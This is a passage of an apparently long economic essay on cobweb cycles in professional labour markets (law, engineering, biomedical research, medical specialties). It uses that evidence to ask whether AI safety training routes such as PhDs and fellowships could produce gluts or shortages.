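But this may have more to do with law schools than with students. Between 1960 and 1972 the number of graduate business schools in the United States nearly doubled, while the number of law schools grew by only 20%. The profession's own association controlled the approval of new schools, and existing schools had little financial reason to expand. The number of law admission tests taken per first-year law student rose from about one in 1958–59 to nearly three in 1970–71. Would-be lawyers had responded strongly to higher pay, but most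 could not get in. Even if students had forecast as naively as Haas and Ezekiel's hog farmers, the shortage of places would have kept the entering class from overshooting.

His equation also links the number of lawyers to the number one year earlier and has no separate term for the effect of the entering class three years before. It is therefore poorly suited to detecting a small cobweb cycle on top of a slow trend.

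Little (1989), in *The Market for Lawyers in British Columbia*, fitted Freeman's cobweb model and Pashigian's long-run model to data from 1951 to 1983. The cobweb model worked better. Estimates of the long-run model contradicted its theory, and statistical tests rejected the restrictions the theory placed on the coefficients. Little concluded that the market corrected itself with a lag of about four years.

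Between the early 1950s and 1982–83, the number of lawyers per 100,000 people in British Columbia rose from 71 to 163. Over the same period, lawyers' incomes rose from 1.14 to 1.40 times those of other professionals. Demand had grown faster than supply, so there was no glut by the usual measure of pay, although many Canadian lawyers at the time believed there were too many of them and were asking for limits on entry.

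Law enrolment can also fall quickly. In 2013, after several weak years for graduate hiring, the number of first-year law students in the United States fell 11% to 39,675, one student fewer than in 1977, according to Adam Smith, Esq.'s *Dynamic Markets* (2013). By then there were 202 approved schools, up from 163 in 1975. With so many places to fill, applicants probably had more influence on the size of the class than in Pashigian's period.

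### Evidence that students look ahead

School teachers make a good test because much of the future demand for them is visible early, since the children who will start school in five years have already been born. Students considering teaching can use those births to forecast demand, or they can go by today's vacancies. Zarkin's *Cobweb versus rational expectations models* (1983) compared these two approaches for public school teachers, and Zarkin returned to the same occupation in a longer article in 1985. Aloysius Siow's *Occupational Choice under Uncertainty* (1984) dealt with people who must choose an occupation before they know what it will pay. Economists usually cite Zarkin and Siow as support for the view that people look ahead when choosing an occupation.

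Because future demand is uncertain, a cohort can do badly even if its forecasts were sound. If demand collapses for reasons no one could have known about, students who weighed all the evidence will lose out along with those who followed the crowd.

Another objection to Freeman's model is that it uses starting salaries. Syverson cites Mark Berger (1988), who found that students tend to choose subjects whose predicted career earnings are rising relative to those of other subjects. Starting salaries may be a poor guide to career earnings, and a student who expects to work for forty years has less reason to worry about a bad first year than the cobweb model assumes.

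Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, took this view back to Freeman's own profession. National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, an account of a workshop at which they presented an earlier version, describes the four equations:

- The pay of engineers depends on how many engineers there are in total and on conditions that shift demand, such as research spending.
- The number of new students depends on expected future pay in engineering, discounted to the present, on the appeal of other professions, and on the number who entered a year earlier.
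- The stock of engineers equals last year's stock, minus those who left, plus newcomers.
- Career prospects equal the discounted pay that entrants expect to earn.

The third equation counts everyone already in the profession, whom the simple cobweb model leaves out.

Ryoo and Rosen used data from a national household survey, the Engineering Manpower Commission and the National Science Foundation. They tried assuming that students forecast pay from future pay, past pay, a mixture of the two, or current pay alone, which is the cobweb case. They concluded that students look ahead, at least in part, and that enrolment is therefore less volatile than a cobweb model predicts. In the 2004 article they called enrolment decisions "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects and found that a model with some forward-looking elements fitted the data reasonably well.

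If students go by current pay, a strong response to pay raises d, and with it r, so the swings get larger. If they forecast pay correctly, a strong response brings in the right number of engineers sooner. Measuring how many students a pay rise attracts therefore cannot show whether a market is stable.

Ryoo and Rosen also concluded that it is a mistake for governments to subsidize engineering training ahead of demand unless officials know more about future conditions than students and employers do. *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions* applies the same framework to Canadian engineers and scientists. Its estimates also support the model and show that relative employment of engineers was quite sensitive to research spending as a share of the economy, especially after 1997.

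### Why the evidence fits both accounts

Freeman's central result is that more students enrol in engineering when engineers' pay is high. Forward-looking students would do the same whenever high pay tends to last. If a pay premium shrinks by 10% a year, about 66% of it is left after four years, so even a student who forecasts perfectly has good reason to respond to today's pay.

The effect of large graduating classes is just as ambiguous, because they deter both naive students, who see that the extra graduates have lowered pay, and forward-looking students, who expect to still be competing with those graduates in four years' time. Syverson noticed that Freeman's and Pashigian's equations for new students were very similar, although they started from opposite assumptions about forecasting. Both equations relate enrolment to demand, pay relative to other professions, and the number of people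 already trained.

Demand for engineers also had large swings of its own. In Syverson's data, research spending alone accounted for 94% of the variation in engineers' starting salaries over the period of Freeman's study. Federal research spending grew quickly until the government cut it back in the mid-1960s. It was falling in the early 1970s and later recovered, mainly because of defense. The great slump and boom in engineering enrolment followed these changes closely. Defense cuts were lowering demand again by the time of the *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1993), a U.S. government report on the supply of scientists and engineers.

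The timing of the peaks also fits an explanation based on public spending. Enrolment peaked in 1957, 1965 and 1982, with gaps of eight and 17 years. A cobweb with a four-year lag predicts a peak about every eight years, which matches only the first gap. With r around 0.7, each disturbance should also fade within a couple of cycles, so something must have kept renewing the swings, and public spending is an obvious candidate. Cobweb overshoot may still have made the booms and slumps larger than spending alone would have, but this evidence suggests it played a smaller part than the enrolment chart implies.

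A better test would measure how each cohort fared after graduating. In the cobweb model, people who enter at the peak predictably lose money. With naive expectations and r = 0.7, a cohort that enrols when pay is $5,000 above equilibrium graduates when it is $3,500 below. If students forecast well, some cohorts will still be unlucky, but high pay or crowded classes at entry should not predict which ones.

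A test of the cobweb model needs many cohorts and must separate bad forecasts from bad luck. Students who began engineering in 1965 graduated around 1969 or 1970, when the market was turning down. They did poorly, but an 18-year-old in 1965 could hardly have foreseen the next decade's research budgets. Even four decades of annual data contain only about three booms, so a few such events can decide the result. A fair test would also follow earnings well beyond the first job, since an early loss may not last.

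Researchers could also check whether students respond to the number of people still in training. Naive students should ignore it, because people still in training have not yet affected pay. In Ryoo and Rosen's model, high existing enrolment deters new students. Syverson's equation gives slight support for this, because enrolment two years earlier has a negative coefficient (−0.43), and those students are still in college. But enrolment one year earlier has a larger positive coefficient (0.90), which looks more like students following other students. Syverson treated the two terms as a kind of moving average, and they may reflect only enrolment's tendency to keep moving in the same direction for a while.

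Changes in demand that people can see coming, such as the effect of birth rates on demand for teachers, would best distinguish forward-looking students from naive ones. If a government announces that it will double a research budget in four years, forward-looking students should start enrolling before salaries change, while naive ones should wait until salaries rise. But the *National Academies* account warns that turning points are much harder to forecast than trends, and that official data often reveal them only years later. Students who forecast sensibly but miss a turning point would therefore look naive when a cobweb matters most.

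### Engineers who skip the queue

All these models describe people who earn an engineering degree and then become engineers, but many people don't follow that path. In *The Engineering Labor Market*, Kuehn and Salzman (2018) report that between a fifth and a quarter of people working as engineers in the United States have degrees in other subjects, and nearly 12% have no college degree. From 1993 to 2013, at most about half of workers with an engineering degree worked as engineers.

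The training lag matters less because workers can move into and out of engineering. In a shortage, employers can hire engineering graduates who have taken other jobs, promote technicians or recruit scientists from neighboring fields. In a surplus, engineers can move into administration or sales. The National Academies cite physicists who went into finance when they could not find suitable jobs in physics. Employers can also redesign the work by using more software or moving research abroad.

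Immigration is the clearest way to add workers without waiting for students to graduate. The National Academy of Engineering dates its importance to 1990, when the United States expanded temporary visas for skilled workers. Immigrants who arrive quickly during a boom hold down pay, so fewer American students enrol and the class that graduates four years later is smaller.

This softens a glut only if people can also leave quickly. If foreign engineers arrive in a boom and settle permanently, they prevent the pay spike but remain in the workforce when demand drops. The earlier formula for quick entrants assumes that they leave as easily as they arrive. Where leaving is harder, quick entry will do more to shorten shortages than gluts.

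Even as routes into engineering, these short cuts have limits. Syverson noted doubts about the quality of engineers from other sources, and found that companies preferred to fill most vacancies with new engineering graduates. A physicist may also be a good substitute in one kind of engineering and useless in another. Kuehn and Salzman point out that engineering covers quite different occupations. Aerospace engineers, for instance, depend on large military and aviation contracts, while civil engineers depend on construction. In the decade to 2014, pay rose sharply for petroleum engineers but barely moved in most other branches. There can therefore be a shortage in one specialism even when there are plenty of engineers overall.

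Ryoo and Rosen did not include immigration as a separate source of supply in their equations, and Syverson counted only people with engineering degrees. If newcomers from elsewhere kept salaries steady during part of the period, an economist who looks only at graduates could mistake that stability for good forecasting by students. The workshop participants also doubted that the model would apply easily to PhDs, who take longer to train and whose pay is harder to predict.

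### Choosing a subject in the age of AI

Students' recent choices of subject still follow job prospects. In South Korea, many of the strongest students now prefer medicine to engineering. *Korea's STEM Talent Challenge*, from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, calls this a rational response to incentives, because quotas on medical training protect doctors' earnings while engineers face more uncertain careers. As with American law schools in the 1960s, the cap on places also keeps the rush of applicants from producing a glut of doctors, so medicine can stay attractive for decades.

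American computer science has no comparable national quota, and the drop of more than 10% in enrolment in the 2025–26 academic year shows how quickly students can turn away. The drop alone does not show how they forecast, because different forecasts could have led to the same choice. A student may have avoided the subject because recent graduates were struggling to find work, which would be the naive response, or because they expected AI to do more of the programming by 2029 or 2030, when this year's entrants finish.

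The next few intakes should be more informative. Forward-looking students will notice that smaller classes now mean fewer competitors later. Unless they expect demand to keep falling, enrolment should level off, or even recover, before the job market for new graduates improves. Naive students will keep leaving for as long as recent graduates struggle, even after the classes following those graduates have become small.

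## Research and medical fields where funding or forecasts drew people in

Engineers train for about four years and can then choose among thousands of employers. Some research and medical fields resemble AI safety more closely than engineering does, because a few institutions control most of the places and students rely on published opinion about where people will be needed. Training also takes longer in most of these fields, so a misleading signal can attract several years of entrants before anyone sees the result.

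### A budget that doubled and then stalled

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main American funder of biomedical research. Its budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Supporters in Congress had asked for the budget to double over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose five. Growth then fell to 3% in 2004 and to zero by 2007, while research costs kept rising.

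Richard Freeman, who had built the cobweb model of engineers, examined the results with fellow economist John Van Reenen. In *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), they report that the budget had lost 10.9% of its real value by 2007.

PhD admissions in biomedical sciences rose by 23% during the five years in which the NIH budget doubled, according to *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015). A biomedical PhD takes about six years, so students who started in 1998 finished around 2004, just as the growth ended, and those who started in 2003 finished around 2009, during a recession. Most graduates then take a postdoc, a temporary research job that also serves as further training.

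Most academic biomedical scientists need an NIH grant called an R01 to run their own laboratories. The table shows what happened to applications for these grants.

| | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for new grants | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 | 20,651 |
| New grants awarded | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 | 3,961 |
| Success rate, new grants | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% | 19.2% |
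| Success rate, renewals | 47.6% | 49.4% | 35.0% | 37.5% |

The doubling barely made new grants easier to win, because applications rose almost as fast as awards. Between 2003 and 2006, new awards fell by a fifth while applications rose by another 18%. If applications had stayed at their 2003 level, the success rate in 2006 would have been about 19% instead of 16%. Some of the extra competition came from the same people applying more often to keep their laboratories open. Successful applicants submitted an average of 1.7 proposals per new award in 2003 and 2.1 in 2007.

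Newcomers suffer most from a slowdown like this, and Freeman and Van Reenen use a standard model of business investment to explain why. If K(t) is the number of working researchers, I(t) the number of newcomers and δ the share who leave each year, then

K(t) = (1 − δ)·K(t−1) + I(t)

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 5% of them leave each year, and funding allows the total to grow by 10% a year. The field needs 150 newcomers in the first year and about 220 in the fifth. If funding then levels off, the field has about 1,610 researchers and needs only about 80 newcomers a year to replace those who leave. Openings for newcomers fall by nearly two-thirds, although nobody has cut the budget or lost a job.

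In biomedicine, the number of postdocs rose quickly during the doubling, while the number of scientists running their own laboratories barely changed. About three-quarters of postdocs in the 1970s went on to academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen expected that at most 20 to 30% of the larger number of postdocs in the 2000s would get academic research posts. The doubling caused only part of this decline, since the number of postdocs per tenured life scientist had already risen from 0.54 in 1987 to 0.77 by 1999.

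People who had trained before the boom did better. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* follows scientists who started NIH fellowships between 1992 and 1994. The number of PhD faculty at medical schools grew by 48% between 1993 and 2004, and biotechnology companies were expanding. Even so, more of these fellows ended up in industry than in tenured academic research posts. Without the biotechnology companies, crowding in universities would have been worse.

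### Grants that pay for trainees

The engineering students Freeman studied mostly responded to demand from employers, who did not pay for their degrees. In biomedical research, the same grant can create both a job for a trained scientist and a place for a new student. Senior scientists run the laboratories, but graduate students and postdocs do most of the hands-on work, so a scientist who wins a larger grant often hires more students, whether or not there will be permanent posts for them later.

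Blume-Kohout and Clack (2013) found in *Are Graduate Students Rational?* that each additional student place funded by NIH was associated with about one additional new graduate student in the same year. At a workshop on forecasting the supply of scientists, two university administrators said federal research funding mattered far more than student demand in deciding how many graduate students to support.

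The cobweb equations need another term to include this. Let M be the amount of grant money. Each unit of it raises what employers will pay for a given number of researchers by j, and brings in k more trainees, who finish one training lag later:

w(t) = a + j·M(t) − b·L(t)

L(t) = c + d·w(t−1) + k·M(t−1)

If M rises permanently by one unit, equilibrium pay changes by (j − bk)/(1 + bd). Pay falls when bk is larger than j, meaning the grants train more people than they create jobs for.

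In the earlier invented example, each extra entrant lowers pay by $100 and each extra $1,000 of pay attracts eight more people. If a grant programme creates enough work for 30 more people per cohort at the old level of pay but funds 50 more trainees, pay first rises by $3,000, because the jobs arrive before the trainees do. The higher pay attracts another 24 people, so the next cohort is 74 larger than before and its pay is $4,400 below the original level. After the swings die out, newcomers' pay settles about $1,100 below where it started, although the field employs more people than before.

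Foreign-born scientists, about half of whom had earned their PhDs abroad, filled many of the extra postdoc positions, so laboratories did not have to wait for American students to finish. This ended the shortage sooner, but the students whom the same grants had brought into PhD programmes had not yet graduated.

Postdoc positions can also hide a glut, because people can wait in them until a permanent job comes up. Hur and colleagues found that after the doubling began, US citizens stayed in postdocs longer without publishing more. Prospective students may see that nearly all graduates find work and not realise how much of it is temporary. In the simple cobweb model, a glut quickly lowers pay and discourages the next cohort, but postdocs may delay that effect by years.

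Blume-Kohout and Clack also tested whether students look ahead. When biomedical scientists' pay rose by 1% relative to the alternatives, graduate enrolment rose by about 3.4%. Pay and job growth six years later, when the students would be looking for work, had no significant relationship with enrolment. This supports the cobweb model, but each of these tests used only eight yearly observations. Even students who looked ahead might not have foreseen the frozen budget and the recession.

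Their estimates imply fairly weak swings even if every student is naive. They found that 10% more biomedical scientists would lower relative pay by about 7.5%, but each year's PhD graduates equal only about 3% of the workforce. A class that is 10% too large therefore lowers pay by about 0.2% and reduces later entry by less than 1%. Six such classes in a row, covering a full training lag, would reduce entry by about 4.5%, so the response ratio r would be roughly 0.45.

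Entry didn't collapse after the budget stalled. Blume-Kohout and Clack quote the economist Paula Stephan, who asked in 2012 why people kept coming to graduate school when job prospects were so poor. One likely reason is that funded places were still available. Students who receive a stipend and enjoy research may enrol even if they expect to leave the field later.

### Shortages that forecasters expected

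In the late 1980s, published forecasts drew people toward university teaching. In *Prospects for Faculty in the Arts and Sciences* (1989), William Bowen, a former president of Princeton, and Julie Ann Sosa predicted serious shortages of university teachers. The *New York Times* reported their conclusions on its front page.

According to Ehrenberg's *Projections of Shortages* (1991), Bowen and Sosa used the ages of existing faculty to estimate how many would retire, die or leave each year. They added the posts that growing student numbers would require, assuming that the number of students per teacher would stay low. On the supply side, universities had awarded 32,000 to 34,000 doctorates a year for two decades, and a growing share of new PhDs were taking jobs outside universities. Even under their most optimistic assumptions, Bowen and Sosa projected a 43% underproduction of new PhDs in the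 arts and sciences between 1997 and 2002, and 66% in the humanities and social sciences.

Both parts of the forecast were wrong. The University of California's *Workforce Projections and Job Market Trends for Graduate and Professional Degree Recipients* (1999) reports that the number of new doctorates rose by 30% between 1986 and 1996. States cut university budgets during the recession of the early 1990s. The number of full-time faculty grew by less than 3% between 1991 and 1995, and the number of newly hired full-time faculty fell by nearly 8%.

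Humanities PhDs typically took seven to eight years, so a student who enrolled in 1989 because of the forecast might have finished in 1997, the first year of the predicted shortage. That December, a Modern Language Association committee reported that new PhDs in English and foreign languages were still increasing faster than full-time faculty openings.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the non-medical research at American universities, made an even more influential forecast. Its analysts projected a "shortfall" of 692,000 bachelor's degrees in natural science and engineering between 1985 and 2010. According to Wells (1992), in *NSF Review*, they defined a shortfall as the gap between a past or expected number and the actual or adjusted number, so fewer graduates than in the past would count as a shortfall even if there were enough for every job. By 1991, when Mervis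 described the dispute in *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage*, the figure was about 675,000 and had become a prediction of missing scientists and engineers.

The study had also received little outside scrutiny. Wells, an official at the General Accounting Office, contacted nine people whom NSF had listed as reviewers. Eight said they had given no formal comments, and the ninth could not remember. West (1994) reports that experts told a House subcommittee the shortage had never occurred and that many fields had a surplus.

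Richard Atkinson, then president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, used a draft NSF study in 1990 to predict a shortage of several thousand PhD scientists and engineers a year. The study projected that retirements, college enrolment and research spending would raise demand, while the number of new PhDs would peak in 1993 and then fall by nearly 17% over ten years. There were 26% more new PhDs in 1993 than projected, and the number rose another 8% by 1996. Meanwhile, the recession and the end of the Cold War reduced demand.

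Nobody has a good measure of how much the forecasts themselves added to the surplus. The University of California's planners thought the forecasts had partly caused the growth in PhDs. But most people who finished a science PhD in 1993 had started around 1987, before Bowen and Sosa's book or Atkinson's article came out, and NSF had underestimated how many students were already on their way to a PhD. The forecasts may have persuaded later students to enrol, and universities and governments to support them.

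Entry fell once the poor job market became widely known. Between 1991 and 1996, the number of first-time, full-time graduate students fell by 15% in the physical sciences and 20% in engineering. These figures include master's students, so the fall in new PhD students may have been larger or smaller. The planners warned that the smaller classes could eventually lead to a shortage, as would be expected in a cobweb cycle.

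By then, some forecasters were predicting too few jobs. In 1995 William Massy and Charles Goldman projected that about 22% of new science and engineering PhDs might fail to find suitable work, including 44% of those in mechanical engineering. Their model assumed that the conditions of the early 1990s would last. The University of California's planners noticed that forecasts made before the recession tended to predict shortages, while those made during it were more pessimistic. A student who trusts such a forecast may therefore be reacting to current conditions without realizing it.

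### What the forecasters learned

NSF and the Sloan Foundation later paid for a workshop on improving these forecasts, where Ryoo and Rosen presented their model of engineers. According to the workshop report, the National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000), no attempt since the 1950s to predict shortages and surpluses had produced accurate forecasts.

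According to one workshop paper, employment and pay in a profession depend on at least ten outside factors, and forecasters can predict only two or three of them well over twenty years, mainly the ages of the population. Research budgets and new technology are much harder to predict.

But most of the models also had an avoidable fault. They projected supply and demand separately and called the difference a gap, leaving out the higher pay, immigration, and moves between fields that help close such gaps. They also left out how readers would respond to the forecasts. Students who enrol because they expect a shortage help to prevent it. If every university foresees the same wave of retirements and hires early, there is no shortage when the retirements come. As in Muth's theory, a forecast that many people act on can be right only if it takes their response into account.

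The committee thought that regularly updated forecasting models, with honest statements of uncertainty, would have given earlier warning in the 1990s. It said that students mainly need a rough picture of the job market they will face when they finish, including their chances of success, and that providing this does not require a large survey.

The committee also recommended that NSF stop producing or sponsoring "official" forecasts and concentrate on collecting data. An agency that pays for scientific training may appear to have an interest in predicting a shortage of scientists. John Armstrong, a retired vice president of IBM, added that predictions of shortage get much more publicity than predictions of falling demand. If so, students will hear more about shortages than surpluses, even if forecasters wrongly predict both equally often.

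### Cancer doctors and their job market

Radiation oncologists treat cancer with radiation. American medical students apply in their final year for a residency, a hospital post in which doctors train in a specialty. A radiation oncology residency lasts four years and follows a year of general training, so students choose the specialty about five years before they look for a permanent job.

About 200 students a year applied to radiation oncology residencies in the mid-2010s, after a decade of growth, according to *Beyond 'charting outcomes' in the radiation oncology match*. Vassantachart, Hwang and colleagues (2020) found in *Residency Match Trends, Racial Disparity, and Matching Amid a Pandemic* that the number of applicants who made the specialty their first choice fell from 223 in 2017 to 155 in 2020. In 2020 there were 0.82 applicants per place, the lowest ratio on record. Among students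 at MD-granting schools, which are the majority of American medical schools, the number of applicants fell from 194 in 2018 to 163 in 2019 and 119 in 2023.

One common explanation for the fall in applications to radiation oncology is the growth in residency places, because more residents now mean more specialists looking for jobs later. *An Antidote to Decreasing Interest in Radiation Oncology* also lists limited choice about where to work, demanding licensing requirements and a heavy emphasis on research. In a 2021 survey, 60.8% of medical students had had no contact with the specialty at medical school. But this lack of contact was probably also common when applications were rising, so it does little to explain a sudden fall.

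Doctors in training had similar worries in Canada. *Radiation Oncology Resident and Program Director Perceptions of the Job Market* includes interviews with 20 residents, who described the market as poor and believed that graduates needed several years to find full-time work. The most common explanations were delayed retirement and too many graduates. These are the perceptions of a small group, but medical students hear such views when they ask residents about the field.

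Since then, more of the American places have filled. According to *Strategic Medical Student Engagement Enhances Knowledge, Interest, and Recruitment in Radiation Oncology*, 24 to 28 places a year, or 13 to 16% of the total, were still open after the main round of matching from 2021 to 2023. Only nine were open in 2024 and three in 2025.

This recovery came too early to be the second half of a cobweb. The small class of 2020 would not finish until about 2025, so it could hardly have caused the shortage of specialists that draws students back in a cobweb. Students may have expected fewer competitors, or recruitment efforts may have worked.

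The number of doctors in training also fell less than student interest did. While applicants outnumbered places, the number of residents grew because hospitals added places. When applicants became scarce, hospitals could fill some places in a second round or with people from other backgrounds. Counts of first-choice applicants or MD students therefore exaggerate any future shortage of specialists.

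Anesthesiology went through a larger swing. According to *The 2022 and 2023 Emergency Medicine Residency Match*, there was a call for more anesthesiologists in the 1980s, and the number of doctors finishing training quadrupled between 1984 and 1993. Jobs did not keep pace. After newspapers and magazines reported the problem, students turned away, and in 1995 as few as 44% of training places were filled. Emergency medicine followed a similar path more slowly. A call for new programmes came in 1995, training places grew by 74% between 2008 and 2019, and the specialty had trouble filling them in 2022 and 2023.

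### Telling a cobweb from a funding bust

A funding bust creates a glut of workers when demand falls or stops growing after people have started training, as in the recent slump in computer science. A cobweb would create one even if demand stayed level.

| Field | What drew people in | Training lag | What they met | Later entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical research | NIH budget doubled, 1998–2003 | About 6 years, plus a postdoc | Frozen budget, then recession | No collapse |
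| Physical sciences and engineering | Forecasts of shortage, late 1980s | About 6 years for a PhD | Recession and defense cuts | Down 15–20%, 1991–96 |
| Anesthesiology | Call for more doctors, 1980s | About 4 years | Too few jobs | As few as 44% of places filled in 1995 |
| Radiation oncology | Popular specialty with more training places | About 5 years | Concerns about too many graduates | First-choice applicants down 30%, 2017–20 |

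Anesthesiology comes closest to a cobweb cycle. A shortage led to a large increase in training, which led to a surplus and then to a collapse in entry. A full cycle would require the small classes of the mid-1990s to cause a new shortage when they finished training, around the end of the decade.

The biomedical case is mainly a funding bust on top of a steadier oversupply. The number of postdocs per permanent post was rising well before 1998, and new students kept arriving after the bust. Students' responses to pay probably made the crowding somewhat worse, but with r around 0.45, they can't account for most of it. In the physical sciences, the fall in entry looks like a cobweb, but the recession and defense cuts would have hurt new PhDs even without the forecasts.

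Prospective entrants can get early warning of a cobweb from the number of people already in training, but to foresee a funding bust, they have to look at the funder's plans. Part of the NIH bust was foreseeable in this way, because the budget doubling was planned to end after five years and openings shrink when growth stops. But almost nobody expected the budget to fall behind inflation, and NIH's director later said that people had not imagined it even in their worst scenario.

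## What a cobweb in AI safety would require

The tests that economists ran on engineers and lawyers used decades of enrolment and salary figures, and AI safety is too young to have them. An easier check is whether the field has the features that produce a cobweb. The argument that it does has five premises:

1. Entrants choose by present signals.
2. Training is slow compared with changes in demand.
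3. The signal weakens when the trained entrants arrive.
4. People cannot move in or out quickly.
5. Entry falls when the signal weakens.

A full cobweb needs all of these conditions, and the result depends on which one fails. Entrants who forecast well would not overshoot. Quick training or easy switching would keep gluts and shortages brief or small. If the signal never weakened, or people kept entering when it did, a glut could last for years with no shortage after it.

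### The signals that stand in for pay

Freeman could treat starting salaries as the demand signal for engineers. Someone considering AI safety can look at pay, vacancies, grants, fellowship topics and published priorities, and these often conflict.

AI companies pay much more than nonprofits. In late 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a Residency for professors, company founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI safety. It pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* advertisement offers philosophers, economists and lawyers $100,000 to $167,000 for four months of testing and improving how Claude reasons in their fields, which is only partly safety work. MATS, a nonprofit that runs research fellowships in Berkeley and London, paid fellows $5,000 a month plus housing and meals in autumn 2026. It raised the stipend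 to $6,400 a month for the winter cohort, equivalent to $76,800 a year.

Vacancies are more specific, but beginners can often learn little from them. In its *Research Manager* (2026) advertisement, for instance, MATS asks for two to five years of experience, which is a sign of demand for people who started some years ago.

Funding can change before a PhD student finishes. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* supports doctoral students who study how AI systems cooperate or clash. For this round, the foundation announced that it would no longer pay tuition or living costs. Fellows instead get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing, and any extension beyond the first year depends partly on the foundation's funds.

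The topics that fellowships offer also guide people. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collects the projects offered by four fellowships and treats each as a bet on where to train the next researchers. Anthropic's list of research areas for its fellowship, which an applicant can read the same way, includes mechanistic interpretability (working out what computations happen inside a model), AI security and model welfare. MATS added a biosecurity track in autumn 2026. Career advisers publish their priorities more directly. For example, the *AI safety researcher career review* calls for more people with expertise in AI safety work related to China.

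Many people choose AI safety because of a forecast about where AI is heading, and they argue about such forecasts constantly. To be forward-looking in Muth's sense, rather than naive, they have to forecast the supply of researchers as well as the demand. Someone may be right that the world will need many more safety researchers in 2032 and still be wrong about the job market, because several thousand other people made the same forecast.

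The public arguments about whether to do a PhD suggest that entrants pay much less attention to supply. They cover supervisors, computing power, mental health and how soon powerful AI will arrive, but not how many other people will finish in the same year. Some information about supply is available, such as Anthropic's report that more than 200 people have gone through its fellowship since early 2025. The first premise therefore seems broadly right, even for people who think hard about the future of AI.

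### Six years or ten weeks

Training lags in AI safety vary widely. People who earned an American computer science PhD in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from starting the programme, according to *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex* from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). The median for computing as a whole has barely changed in ten years. It was 5.7 years in 2014, 5.8 in 2019 and 5.6 in 2024, according to NCSES's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*.

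A ten-week fellowship is about a thirtieth as long. But entrants respond to the signals they see when they apply, so the lag also includes the wait before a programme starts. Most American PhD applications are due in December for a start the following September. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* gives a deadline of 6 September 2026 for a fellowship that ends on 10 April 2027.

| Route | Time in the programme | From application deadline to finish |
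|---|---|---|
| American computer science PhD | 5.7 years (median) | About 6.5 years |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | 6 months |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | 7 months |
| MATS, winter 2027, with extension | 9 to 15 months | 13 to 19 months |
| Anthropic fellowship, January 2027 cohort | 4 months | About 7 months |
| Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks, 3 months or 6 months | Depends on the start date |

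Policy fellowships are similar. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes one in Washington that ran from June to August.

A full cycle takes two lags, so it would last about 13 years for PhDs and 14 months for a MATS fellowship without an extension. A short lag also limits how many people can join before anyone sees the result. Someone who applies for a PhD in December 2026 will finish around the spring of 2033, after five more yearly intakes have started. MATS now runs three fellowships a year, so only one or two more cohorts can form before an applicant finishes.

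However, a fellowship is often only one step. MATS reports that about three-quarters of its fellows continue into the extension. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts the field's programmes into stages, starting with introductory courses and then mentored research. The cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) warns that most programmes recruit once or twice a year and have short application windows, so a rejection can delay an applicant by another six to twelve months. An entrant who takes an introductory course, fails once to get a fellowship, then completes one with an extension could easily take two years to get a job.

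Even two years may be slow compared with changes in demand, since what employers want seems to change within that time. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, an earlier study based on 31 interviews, found that large AI companies most wanted people with machine-learning experience who could work through a backlog of experiments. By late 2025, when MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, AI was raising the standard that newcomers had to meet. A year later, Anthropic justified its Residency by saying that framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing matter more as models improve.

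Anthropic's own fellowship changed just as quickly. It began as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, and now lasts four months and takes many times as many fellows. Someone who started a PhD before the pilot to become good at running experiments may still be a student. The second premise therefore holds clearly for PhDs, partly for a series of fellowships, and hardly at all for a single short placement.

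### The dispute over PhDs

How many entrants face the long lag depends on how many choose to do a PhD, and people disagree about whether they should. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a post from late 2024, argues for doing one and recommends Adam Gleave's argument that more people getting into AI safety should. Both focus on research leads, who come up with a line of research and direct others in pursuing it. The field has too few of them, and a PhD gives students years to practise this work.

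Supporters of doing a PhD stress the speed of feedback. Testing an idea can take six months, but a good supervisor can often see within a week that it is unlikely to work, so the student learns from many more ideas. A PhD also offers several years of funding and more freedom than most jobs. Supporters don't recommend it for everyone, and they accept that an engineer learns faster in a good company team and that most AI safety roles don't require a PhD.

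In *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, someone who left a PhD in Germany argues the opposite. A PhD takes three to seven years, depending on the country. Universities have too little computing power for many experiments and no inside access to the most advanced models. Researchers at companies hear about urgent problems first and can put their solutions into use, whereas most academic papers change nothing. The degree is also unnecessary, since the people leading interpretability at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree.

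Both sides agree that quick feedback matters most for learning, but they disagree about where to find it. In the critic's experience, projects run for months or years, with perhaps one meeting a week with a supervisor who may not know the topic well. Supporters accept that many supervisors are like this and tell students to avoid them. The answer therefore depends largely on which supervisor and job a particular person can get.

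Supporters think becoming a research lead takes around five years, and concede that this looks unattractive to anyone who expects AI to transform the world sooner. Lawsen (2023), then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, replied in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* that such forecasts should matter less than people think. Lawsen cited a public forecast with a median of July 2027 for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can, which also gave a 41% chance that it would arrive more than six years later and a 9% chance that it already existed.

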